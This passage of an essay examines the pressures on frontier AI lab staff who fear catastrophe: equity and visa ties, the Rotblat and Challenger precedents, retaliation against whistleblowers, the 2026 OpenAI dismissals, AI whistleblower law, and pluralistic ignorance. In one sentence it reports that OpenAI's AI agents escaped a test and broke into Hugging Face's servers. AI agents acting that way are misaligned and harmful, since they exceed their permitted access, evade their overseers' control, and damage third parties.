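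Vesting discourages people from leaving, and the shares they already own also discourage them from asking the company to stop. Investors value a frontier lab largely for the models they expect it to build, so a long pause could lower its share price. If the price halved, an engineer with $1 million of shares would lose $500,000. When she proposes a pause, she is also asking colleagues who own shares to accept a loss. She would still face her own loss after resigning if she kept her shares. A company that wanted honest advice about pausing could pay more in cash, or offer to buy back shares at a fixed price before a pause began.

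Visas mostly affect how quickly someone can leave. Many foreign engineers in the United States have an H-1B visa, which requires an employer to sponsor them. If they lose or leave a job, they generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. Those applying for permanent residence may also have to repeat part of a process that can take years. A skilled AI engineer could probably find another sponsor in time, but the quickest offer may come from another AI company, so a visa can keep her in the industry even if she leaves her lab.

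Financial and visa ties do not affect everyone equally. A researcher with citizenship and several million dollars in savings can afford to resign, and one who stays probably has some other reason. Nobody seems to have measured how often money or a visa keeps a frightened employee at a frontier lab.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice in 1944. He had begun work on an atomic bomb in England because he feared Hitler would get one first and thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using it. That January he joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, at its laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico.

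In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because the Soviet Union was then an ally and was losing thousands of soldiers a day fighting Germany. He was also talking regularly with the physicist Niels Bohr, who feared a nuclear arms race after the war.

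The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, gives more detail about his decision. In October 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British team, told Rotblat that according to intelligence reports Germany was not working on a bomb, and Rotblat then decided to leave. Sherwin thought this news had arrived later, but Rotblat was sure of the date.

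Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request to leave, and the head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that parts of it were invented. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

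The museum describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. Many others had also joined mainly because they feared a German bomb, and he wondered why they stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some meant to wait until the war ended, because a bomb might end the fighting with Japan quickly and save American lives. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought all these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

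His account relies on his own memory of conversations, some held long afterwards. Once he had announced his decision, he couldn't ask his colleagues about their reasons because he had been ordered to stay silent. The order also meant that they had no chance to be persuaded by his example.

Several of the reasons Rotblat heard have close counterparts in AI labs. Vendrov's teammate, who was there because the technology was cool, was much like the curious physicists. The forum reader who wanted to stay until many workers could demand a pause resembles those who put off their objections until after the test. The successful test at Los Alamos's project in July 1945 made the work harder to stop, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan within a month. An engineer who waits for a more dangerous model before objecting may similarly find that customers, investors and the government already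 want to use it.

The main difference between AI researchers and the Manhattan Project scientists is the race they face. "Someone else will build it" was a strong reason to join the Manhattan Project, but it became a weak reason to stay once Germany had given up on a bomb, and Rotblat did not include it in his list of reasons. His fear of a German bomb was also specific enough that new evidence could remove it. An AI researcher who stays because of competition has several rivals in at least two countries, and no single intelligence report could show that all of them had stopped, so her reason for staying, which may be sound, could last her whole career.

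Rotblat's departure had no obvious effect on the bomb, which suggests that r was close to 1 in his case. His later work may have mattered more. He moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from many countries discussed how to reduce the danger. He and the Conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Yet in 1985 he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

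## What speaking out or leaving costs one person

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond when an organisation is going wrong. People can try to change it from inside, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. A customer who complains to the baker about bad bread is using voice, and one who buys bread elsewhere is using exit. The baker learns more from the complaint, but will take it more seriously if the customer might leave.

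Leaving an organisation is less of an escape when its failures affect everyone. Hirschman pointed out that parents who move a child out of a failing public school still live among the people it educates badly. Similarly, an engineer who resigns from a frontier lab is as exposed to a catastrophe as if she had stayed. Hirschman thought people in such organisations often stay to prevent the worst, and find it harder to leave as things deteriorate.

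The engineer who thought her lab should delay a training run has spoken up once, at a planning meeting. She could still go to the head of safety, take her concern outside the company, or resign. Each of these steps is riskier for her than the one before, but not necessarily more effective.

### Objecting inside the company

Talking privately with the head of safety would not cost her any salary or shares, and it might delay the run, which nobody outside the company could do by Monday. The main risk is that her managers and colleagues would treat her worse afterwards.

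ECI, an American association for people who run corporate ethics programmes, surveyed 2,845 employees of US companies in 2023 for *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024). Of those who had reported misconduct, 49% believed that someone had retaliated against them. Most often, they said, colleagues or a supervisor had ignored them, or a supervisor had given them unpleasant work. People who reported to more places were more likely to face retaliation, perhaps partly because people keep reporting when the first response is bad.

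The rate in the same series of surveys was 66% in 2020. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) had put it at 44%, up from 22% in 2013. Some of these swings may come from changes to the questions about retaliation, which ECI (2023) acknowledges, and ECI says it can't give worldwide trends from before 2020. The surveys also record only what employees perceived. An engineer whose manager stops inviting her to meetings may be right that it is punishment, or the manager may have reorganised the team.

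Australian researchers who surveyed 7,663 public servants in 118 government agencies in 2006 and 2007 found less ill-treatment. Only 22% of the whistleblowers said managers or co-workers had treated them badly (Crime and Corruption Commission, Queensland, 2007). Most of the bad treatment came from management. A. J. Brown, who led the project, said people could report serious wrongdoing without suffering for it, but only if they did so internally and carefully, had realistic expectations and organised their own support. Even those who succeeded often found the experience psychologically hard.

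A later study by the same project had worse results. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) describes a survey of 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand, 5,055 of whom had raised concerns about wrongdoing. Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions* reports that 81.6% of whistleblowers suffered some negative repercussion and 42% were treated unfairly. Evidently many people suffer repercussions for speaking up without anyone treating them unfairly. Most of the organisations took an unusual interest in handling such reports well, so the figures could be higher elsewhere.

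These studies mostly concern theft, harassment, favouritism and other conduct that an employer officially forbids, whereas the engineer objects to something her employer does openly and legally. Her managers may find her objection less threatening than an accusation of fraud, since nobody will go to prison over it, but they can't resolve it by dismissing a dishonest colleague.

### The night before the Challenger launch

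Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, once raised a concern in almost ideal conditions. Several of them agreed about the danger, they had evidence, and they were talking to the people who could act on it.

Each space shuttle booster was built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to seal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had found soot beyond a seal after a launch in January 1985, when the joint was at about 53°F (12°C). That July he warned his managers in a memo that a failure could cost lives. On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures below freezing for Challenger's launch the next morning. In a conference call that day, Boisjoly and his colleagues told NASA that the shuttle should not launch below 53°F.

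NASA officials challenged the recommendation sharply, and Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnie Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching without asking the engineers to vote. When the call resumed, a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people on board.

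The engineers all knew of one another's worry and had raised it together with their managers and NASA. Their objection failed partly because the managers had the final say. Boisjoly later complained that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. NASA's most senior launch officials also never heard about the argument.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal because earlier shuttles had returned safely despite it. She rejected the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with lives. The engineers' evidence also looked weak that night. Their charts showed damage on both warm and cold flights but left out the flights without damage. All of those had been at 66°F or warmer, so including them would have made the danger of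 cold much clearer. A better presentation might have changed the decision, but an engineer who fears a catastrophe that has never happened has no comparable data to present.

Boisjoly gave his memos to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His managers sidelined him and some colleagues shunned him. He developed headaches, double vision and depression, and doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder. He went on sick leave within months and never returned to his old job. He spent years lecturing on engineering ethics, and in 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for his honesty.

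McDonald testified too, and Thiokol demoted him. After members of Congress objected, the company put him in charge of redesigning the joint, and he worked there for another 15 years. He and Boisjoly had voiced much the same objection, so their different outcomes were due in good part to what other people did afterwards. Boisjoly's illness came partly from retaliation and partly from having watched seven people die in a way he had predicted and tried to prevent.

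### The health of whistleblowers

The best-controlled evidence on whistleblowers' health comes from a Dutch study. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018) compared 27 people who had reported misconduct outside their organisation with several other groups. One group had 135 members of the public, five matched to each whistleblower by sex, age, education and whether they lived with a partner or children.

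On a short general mental health questionnaire, 44% of the whistleblowers had severe problems, compared with 7.4% of the matched group. The rate was 24% among cancer patients and 34% among people with work disabilities, though the difference from cancer patients was not statistically significant after adjusting for age and other characteristics. Most whistleblowers said reporting had done great damage to their work (81%), income (82%) and relationships with colleagues (62%), and none said it had improved their income.

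A second questionnaire covered anxiety, depression, sleep, agoraphobia and distrust of others. It counted symptoms as severe if the score was in the top fifth of the population. About 85% of the whistleblowers had severe symptoms in at least one area, and 48% reached a level that suggests a mental disorder. The 85% is hard to interpret because someone with five chances to score in the top fifth will often do so at least once. If the five scores were unrelated, 67% of ordinary people would have at least one severe score. The scores are related, so the real share is lower, but it is at least 20%. The results for single conditions are easier to interpret. For example, 54% of the whistleblowers had severe depression symptoms, compared with 20% of the population.

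About half the participants had blown the whistle more than four years earlier, and they were no healthier than the rest. This suggests that the harm lasts, although van der Velden and colleagues questioned each person only once and had no record of their earlier health. They thought it highly unlikely that more than 80% had been unwell before they reported anything. They also cite a 1999 American study by Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, in which 84% of whistleblowers reported severe depression or anxiety.

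Both organisations that recruited the 27 participants exist to help whistleblowers. Whistleblowers whose employers treated them badly have more reason to contact such an organisation, so they are more likely to end up in a study. Suppose that employers treat 22 of every 100 whistleblowers badly, as in the first Australian survey, and that 11 of those 22 seek help, but only 4 of the other 78 do. A researcher who used the organisation's address list would then find that 11 out of 15, or 73%, had been treated badly. The Australian survey probably underestimates the risk, because it questioned people who still worked for the government and missed anyone who had been forced out. The true risk for someone who reports outside the company is probably somewhere between what the two studies found, but nobody knows where it lies for AI staff.

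### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A safety researcher can lose her job for talking to outsiders, even if doing so is part of the job. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October, Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed the first report, which described the recipient of the information as an outside AI safety organisation.

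The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the independent organisation that Benton joined. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models could still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

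OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential material, and its employees can break that rule because they think safety requires it. The company may also enforce the rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't judge which of these happened without seeing the documents. The three feared that the dismissals would make colleagues less willing to disagree openly. That could happen even if the dismissals were fully justified, because an engineer who isn't sure what the rule forbids has good reason to avoid saying anything that might break it.

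### Silence as a condition of leaving

Until 2024, OpenAI also discouraged former employees from speaking out. In May of that year, the news site Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. The agreement also barred signatories from mentioning that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the terms, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the terms. OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. The threat of losing equity could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, and the public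 couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they had no criticism or because they were afraid to voice it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to abandon agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to accept open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, and much of what worried them was legal.

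### What the law protects now

California has since partly filled that gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who warn of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. These employees can take their warning to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

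The engineer would probably get little from this law. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and her job is to keep computer chips running. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster, even human extinction, may not count as a specific and substantial danger. The law also doesn't cover an employee who goes to a newspaper. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation.

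No federal law was written specifically for AI whistleblowers. Employees who report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission are protected, which would help someone whose company had lied to investors about safety. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced in May 2025, would also protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to the government or to their own managers. A worker who won a case could get the job back with double the lost pay. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

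The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can report a developer that fails to. If she is treated worse afterwards, her employer must prove that it had another reason. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. These protections come closest to what the 2024 letter asked for, but they would be of little practical use to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

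Laws that protect whistleblowers don't guarantee them a remedy. Griffith University's *Most deserving whistleblowers get no protection new research shows* (2021) describes an analysis of more than 1,300 whistleblowing cases in 33 Australian organisations. More than half of the public-interest whistleblowers who suffered serious repercussions received no remedy, despite protection laws that had been in place for many years.

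### The resignations of 2026

Resigning in public needs no legal finding and shows that the person was willing to give something up. Its effect depends heavily on luck and timing. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril", and an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns. At about the same time Hieu Pham, who was still working at OpenAI, wrote that he finally felt the existential threat from AI. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that the subject barely registered in Congress or the White House, and that most people at the companies remained optimistic.

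Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention. According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Sharma's post reached about 1 million views in two days and Jan Leike's in 2024 reached 6.1 million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

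Coxon was less senior than Leike and said much the same thing. His colleagues' public support helped his post spread, but Lichtenberg also points to growing anger over data centres, which had turned many Americans against the industry since February. A post may also spread just because it is already spreading, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. People deciding whether to resign cannot know in advance whether their warning will reach a million people or a hundred million.

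Coxon gave up less than some people who might follow him. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, that no equity there vested before six months, and that he still had shares in OpenAI. An engineer who left a company after five years might give up more money and leave most of her friends behind. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later if the race continued. Because he was not accusing the company of breaking the law, whistleblower statutes gave him little protection, and resigning was one of the few ways to make his point forcefully.

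According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, responded that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building. An organisation can answer criticism in this way indefinitely, because agreeing does not commit it to changing anything.

David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's work had given him detailed knowledge of how the company handled releases, and by leaving he gave up any chance of influencing the next one from inside.

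In November, Coxon argued at Stanford University that labs "only give lip service to slowing down" in order to prevent a mass exodus of employees (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). His criticism also implies that the labs care whether their staff leave, roughly as Hirschman would have expected. But a lab can easily manage without one researcher, even if it fears losing hundreds.

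### Whether leaving brought relief

Leaving should help most with moral distress, since someone who has resigned no longer has to do work she thinks is wrong. But it gives her no reason to fear the technology less. She also loses access to new models, and perhaps the only colleagues who understood why she was afraid, so she may feel lonelier and even less able to change anything.

Two months after his widely read resignation, Coxon told an audience of about 200 at Stanford that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind". He had concluded that only governments could slow the race, and that getting them to do it would take political activism, which he found embarrassing. He didn't say he regretted leaving. Leaving may have been easier for Benton, because he went straight to METR and could continue doing safety work.

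No study seems to have compared the mental health of people who left frontier labs with that of people who stayed. Public accounts probably underrepresent people who felt better after resigning, since they have little reason to give interviews. The engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues who quit over the insurance software was anxious and depressed afterwards, but he had also just lost his income.

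Bob Ebeling, another of the Thiokol engineers who had tried to stop the Challenger launch, retired soon after the accident. In January 2016, aged 89, he told the American broadcaster NPR that he still felt guilty and should have done more. Hundreds of listeners wrote to him. George Hardy, one of the NASA officials who had challenged the engineers on the conference call, also wrote to say he had done everything he should have and was not to blame. Ebeling said the letters had eased his mind, and he died a few weeks later.

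## Why colleagues do not know how worried the others are

The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch knew before the conference call that they agreed with one another, but the engineer who asked for a delay at Thursday's planning meeting did not know what her colleagues thought. If six of them sat silently at the table while she spoke, four could have shared her worry without her knowing.

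The four colleagues who kept quiet each had a small reason. One hadn't read the test results, and another thought the meeting had run on long enough. Each knew that their own silence hid a worry, but took the others' silence to mean they were happy with the plan. They all left thinking that most of the team disagreed with the woman who had objected, which made it harder to speak up the following week. She will probably say less next time too, and then the others will lose the only sign of disagreement they had seen.

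Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, which is when most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that most others do not. This mistake is easy to make, even when nobody lies or fears the boss, because people have to judge what others think from how they behave, and most people try to look calm at work.

### Drinking at Princeton

The best-known evidence comes from studies of drinking at Princeton University that Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. They asked 132 students to rate their own comfort with students' drinking habits, and the average student's comfort, on an 11-point scale. The students rated themselves at about 5.3 on average, and the average student at about 7. In a second study, students thought they were less comfortable than their own friends as well. They also overestimated how alike other students' opinions were.

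Prentice and Miller found that over a term, men's own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed to be normal, while women's did not. In another study, about a ban on beer kegs, students who wrongly thought their opinion was unusual felt less attached to the university and expected to attend fewer reunions. Similarly, a worried engineer at a lab where her colleagues seem calm might feel lonely, or she might gradually become calm herself. If enough worried engineers became calm, the mistaken belief that everyone was calm would come true.

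Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tested whether correcting the mistake changes behaviour. They randomly assigned 452 new Princeton students to one of two kinds of discussion, held during the students' first weeks there. In one kind, students learned that people on campus overestimate each other's comfort with drinking, and talked about why. In the other, they discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students from the first kind reported drinking significantly less than the others. The discussion seems to have weakened the pressure to drink like everyone else.

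This is encouraging, but the students reported their own drinking, and only some of them answered the later questionnaire. Those who had just learned that their classmates disliked heavy drinking may have been more likely to understate their own. The same doubt applies to the 1993 studies, since some students may have described themselves as more moderate than they were.

### What people think others would give for the climate

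In 2021 and 2022, Gallup interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. They also asked how many out of 100 people in the same country would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they would give the money, but the average guess was 43%. The average guess was too low in every country.

People who guessed that more others would give were also more willing to give themselves. For each extra percentage point in a person's guess, their own likelihood of saying yes was 0.46 points higher. If the guess causes the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willing people may assume that others are like them, in which case correcting their guesses would raise willingness much less.

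*Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, a set of five experiments that Kevin Tiede and colleagues ran with about 5,000 people in Germany and the United States, makes the smaller effect look more likely. Milligan (2026) describes the results in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*. In one experiment, 37% of participants said they were willing to donate 1% of their income to the conservation charity WWF, slightly more than the 34% that participants guessed on average. When the researchers gave them the chance to donate, only 4% did, far fewer than the 23% they had guessed.

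Tiede and colleagues think both errors arise because people who are unsure of a proportion tend to guess towards the middle, which is too low for common opinions and too high for rare acts. In two further experiments, telling participants that 68% of people were willing to donate increased their own stated willingness but had no clear effect on how many gave money. Mauro Bertolotti, a psychologist who was not involved in the research, doubted that such simplified tests capture how people decide to donate in real life.

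If people at a frontier lab have the same habit, whether they guess too high or too low depends on how many of their colleagues are worried. They will probably underestimate the number on a team where 80% fear a catastrophe, and may overestimate it on a team where only 10% do. An engineer could also underestimate how many colleagues are afraid while overestimating how many would resign over it.

### People who hide their views on purpose

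The economist Timur Kuran described a more deliberate kind of concealment in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He called it preference falsification: misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. An engineer does this if she wants to stop a launch but tells her manager she is excited about it because she expects to suffer for objecting.

Preference falsification can cause pluralistic ignorance, but either can occur without the other. A crowd may applaud a dictator while everyone in it knows that the rest are pretending too. Nobody at Thursday's meeting said anything false, but they all misjudged how worried the others were.

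Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. He cites a survey of East Germans from a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. People tend to believe afterwards that they saw an event coming, so the real surprise may have been even greater. Hidden opinions are only part of the explanation, because East Germans also had no way of knowing that the Soviet Union would keep its troops in their barracks.

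Pressure can also make people hide that they are calm. At the Anthropic lunch that Vendrov described, there was an awkward pause after one person said that some of them were there because the technology was cool. In a team where people treat fear as a sign of seriousness, someone who thinks the danger is small may keep quiet or give a higher estimate than they believe. A worried colleague could then overestimate how many others agree with her.

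### What employees don't tell their bosses

Colleagues may know that they agree and still not tell anyone in charge. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for business degrees. Thirty-four had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The concern was most often a colleague's or boss's poor performance, but 22.5% mentioned disagreement with company policies or decisions and 20% mentioned ethics or fairness. Some could talk to their bosses about a particular task or project but not about wider problems in the organisation.

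The interviewees gave these reasons for their silence, often more than one each:

| Reason | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| A hierarchy or culture that discouraged speaking up | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| A feeling that it would make no difference | 25% |
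| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

Laws against retaliation deal mainly with punishment, which fewer than a quarter of the interviewees mentioned. They cannot make colleagues keep liking someone, or make a manager act on what that person says. The reasons also reinforce one another. If people get a reputation for making trouble, others may stop sharing information with them, so they do their jobs less well and become easier to ignore.

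Of the 34 who had kept silent, 26 said that colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up," said a woman at an internet consulting firm. Many had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. The sample was small, and people with a story to tell may have been more likely to volunteer for a study about speaking up. Milliken and colleagues also didn't interview the participants' coworkers, so some of the 26 may have been wrong about them. But if most were right, they would have learned nothing new from an anonymous poll showing that everyone was worried, and they needed a boss who would listen instead.

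### Why private agreement isn't enough

Suppose the engineer now talks privately with each of the four colleagues who share her worry. She learns that all four are worried, and each learns that she is, but none of the four knows that the other three are worried. If she proposes that they object together, each may still imagine being the only one to join her.

Philosophers and game theorists distinguish mutual knowledge from common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the teacher will be late. Each might think that she alone knows. If one of them says aloud that the teacher will be late, they all know that the others know.

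An announcement can be useful even if everyone already knows its content. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, several people at a picnic have eaten spare ribs, and two of them have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which everyone can already see, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy people wipe their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons: "If my face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen only clean faces, realised she was messy and wiped her face. She didn't, so I must be messy too." Both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have concluded anything from the other's failure to move.

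### Two colleagues and an unreliable e-mail system

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that people can exchange many messages and still be far from common knowledge. *Supplement to Common Knowledge* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, 2022) works through the proof with numbers, and the following office version simplifies it slightly.

Maya and Tom work at the same lab. There is a 49% chance that tests have uncovered a serious fault in a new model, and Maya will find out whether they have. If there is a fault and both object to the launch, each gains 2. Anyone who objects alone, or when there is no fault, loses 4. Staying quiet gives 0.

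If there is a fault, Maya's computer automatically emails Tom's. His computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Maya and Tom each see how many messages their own computer has sent, and must then decide separately whether to object.

1. If there is no fault, Maya stays quiet.
2. Suppose that Tom has received nothing. Either there is no fault, which had a 51% chance, or there is one and Maya's message went astray, which had a 4.9% chance (49% × 10%). It is about 91% likely that there is no fault, so he stays quiet.
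3. Suppose that Maya has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message went astray (10%), or it arrived and Tom's confirmation went astray (90% × 10% = 9%). The first is slightly more likely, with a probability of 10/19, or about 53%. In that case Tom has received nothing and will stay quiet. Even if he would object in the other case, objecting is worth at most 2 × 0.47 − 4 × 0.53, or about −1.2, to Maya. So she stays quiet.
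4. Suppose that Tom has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. It is again about 53% likely that his own last message went astray. If it did, Maya has had no reply, and by step 3 she stays quiet. So he does too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations. A person waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely that their own last message failed than that the reply did, and the previous step showed that the other person stays quiet if that message failed. So neither objects. A more reliable e-mail system doesn't help, because when no reply arrives, the probability that one's own message failed never falls below 50%.

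The result depends on the payoffs. If a joint objection were worth 5 to each of them instead of 2, Maya's calculation in step 3 would give 5 × 0.47 − 4 × 0.53, slightly more than zero. They could then both object after one message and one confirmation. An engineer who thinks a joint objection would prevent a catastrophe might value it far above her own loss, in which case it would not follow from Rubinstein's argument that she must stay quiet.

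Who sends the messages also matters. *Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”* considers a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose a third colleague e-mails Maya and Tom separately about the fault, and nobody confirms receipt. If either gets the message, they know there is a 90% chance the other got it too. If each plans to object on receiving it, objecting is worth 2 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. That is better than staying quiet, so they can act together without a long chain of confirmations.

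### What public events add

A meeting, unlike a series of e-mails, lets people see one another receive the news. The political scientist Michael Chwe bases his book *Rational Ritual* (2001) on this point. In one of his examples, two co-workers are at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to invite them both for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. If both hear the shout but can't see each other, each may stay on the bus for fear that the other missed it. If they catch each other's eye as the friend shouts, they can both get off.

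Chwe thought that ceremonies, rallies and widely watched broadcasts work in a similar way. He found that companies tended to advertise on the most popular television programmes, and to pay more per viewer, when they sold products such as computers, which people want partly because others use them. Viewers of a popular programme know that millions of others have seen the same advertisement. The companies may also have chosen these programmes because they reach people who watch little else.

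The obvious objection is that real people meet for lunch without any infinite chain of reasoning. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (Sbardolini, 2024) reviews several versions of it. Some philosophers have argued that a finite mind can't hold infinitely many thoughts about what others know. The usual reply is that it doesn't have to, just as someone can understand what whole numbers are without listing them all.

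Harvey Lederman gives a harder argument, in which two people look at a boat whose mast is three metres tall. The first can't rule out that it looks slightly shorter to the second, who might not rule out that it looks slightly shorter still to the first. After enough such steps, it isn't common knowledge between them that the mast is at least one metre tall, although both can plainly see that it is. Sbardolini accepts that some of these arguments work against ordinary people, and concludes that only ideally rational people have common knowledge, and that their behaviour is no guide to ours. *Contra Common Knowledge*, a post on a forum for AI alignment researchers, also argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world.

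The e-mail game poorly predicts what two engineers would do, because most people would consider the matter settled after a couple of confirmations. But nobody in this debate denies that people rely on public information. Five engineers who have heard one another object in the same room are in a better position than five who have each confided in a friend, whether or not philosophers would call this common knowledge.

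### AI labs after September 2026

Some of the conditions for pluralistic ignorance existed at AI labs before September. Coxon had complained that senior people expressed fear privately but chose sensible-sounding words for the press. A junior engineer who knew her company's leaders mainly from interviews could have thought they were much calmer than they were. If Marks was right that senior staff were the most worried, the people with the most influential opinions were hiding the most worry.

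Other evidence suggests that colleagues always had some idea of how worried the others were. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes a CNN report in which a researcher who had recently left an AI company said that the danger was a common subject at Silicon Valley parties. The researcher said that anyone who spent a few hours in that community would realise that a very substantial number of people were worried. This conflicts with Sun's account of San Francisco, where "doomer" was an insult. Both accounts may be accurate, because people choose whom they socialise with. An engineer who worked on chips and socialised with start-up founders might have heard much less about the fear than a safety researcher in the same building.

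After Coxon resigned, dozens of people in the industry, including Hubinger and Marks, publicly supported what he had said. An employee of a frontier lab could hardly have missed this, or think that her colleagues had. She may still not know which of the people who sit near her are afraid, but she can no longer reasonably believe that she is nearly alone in her fear.

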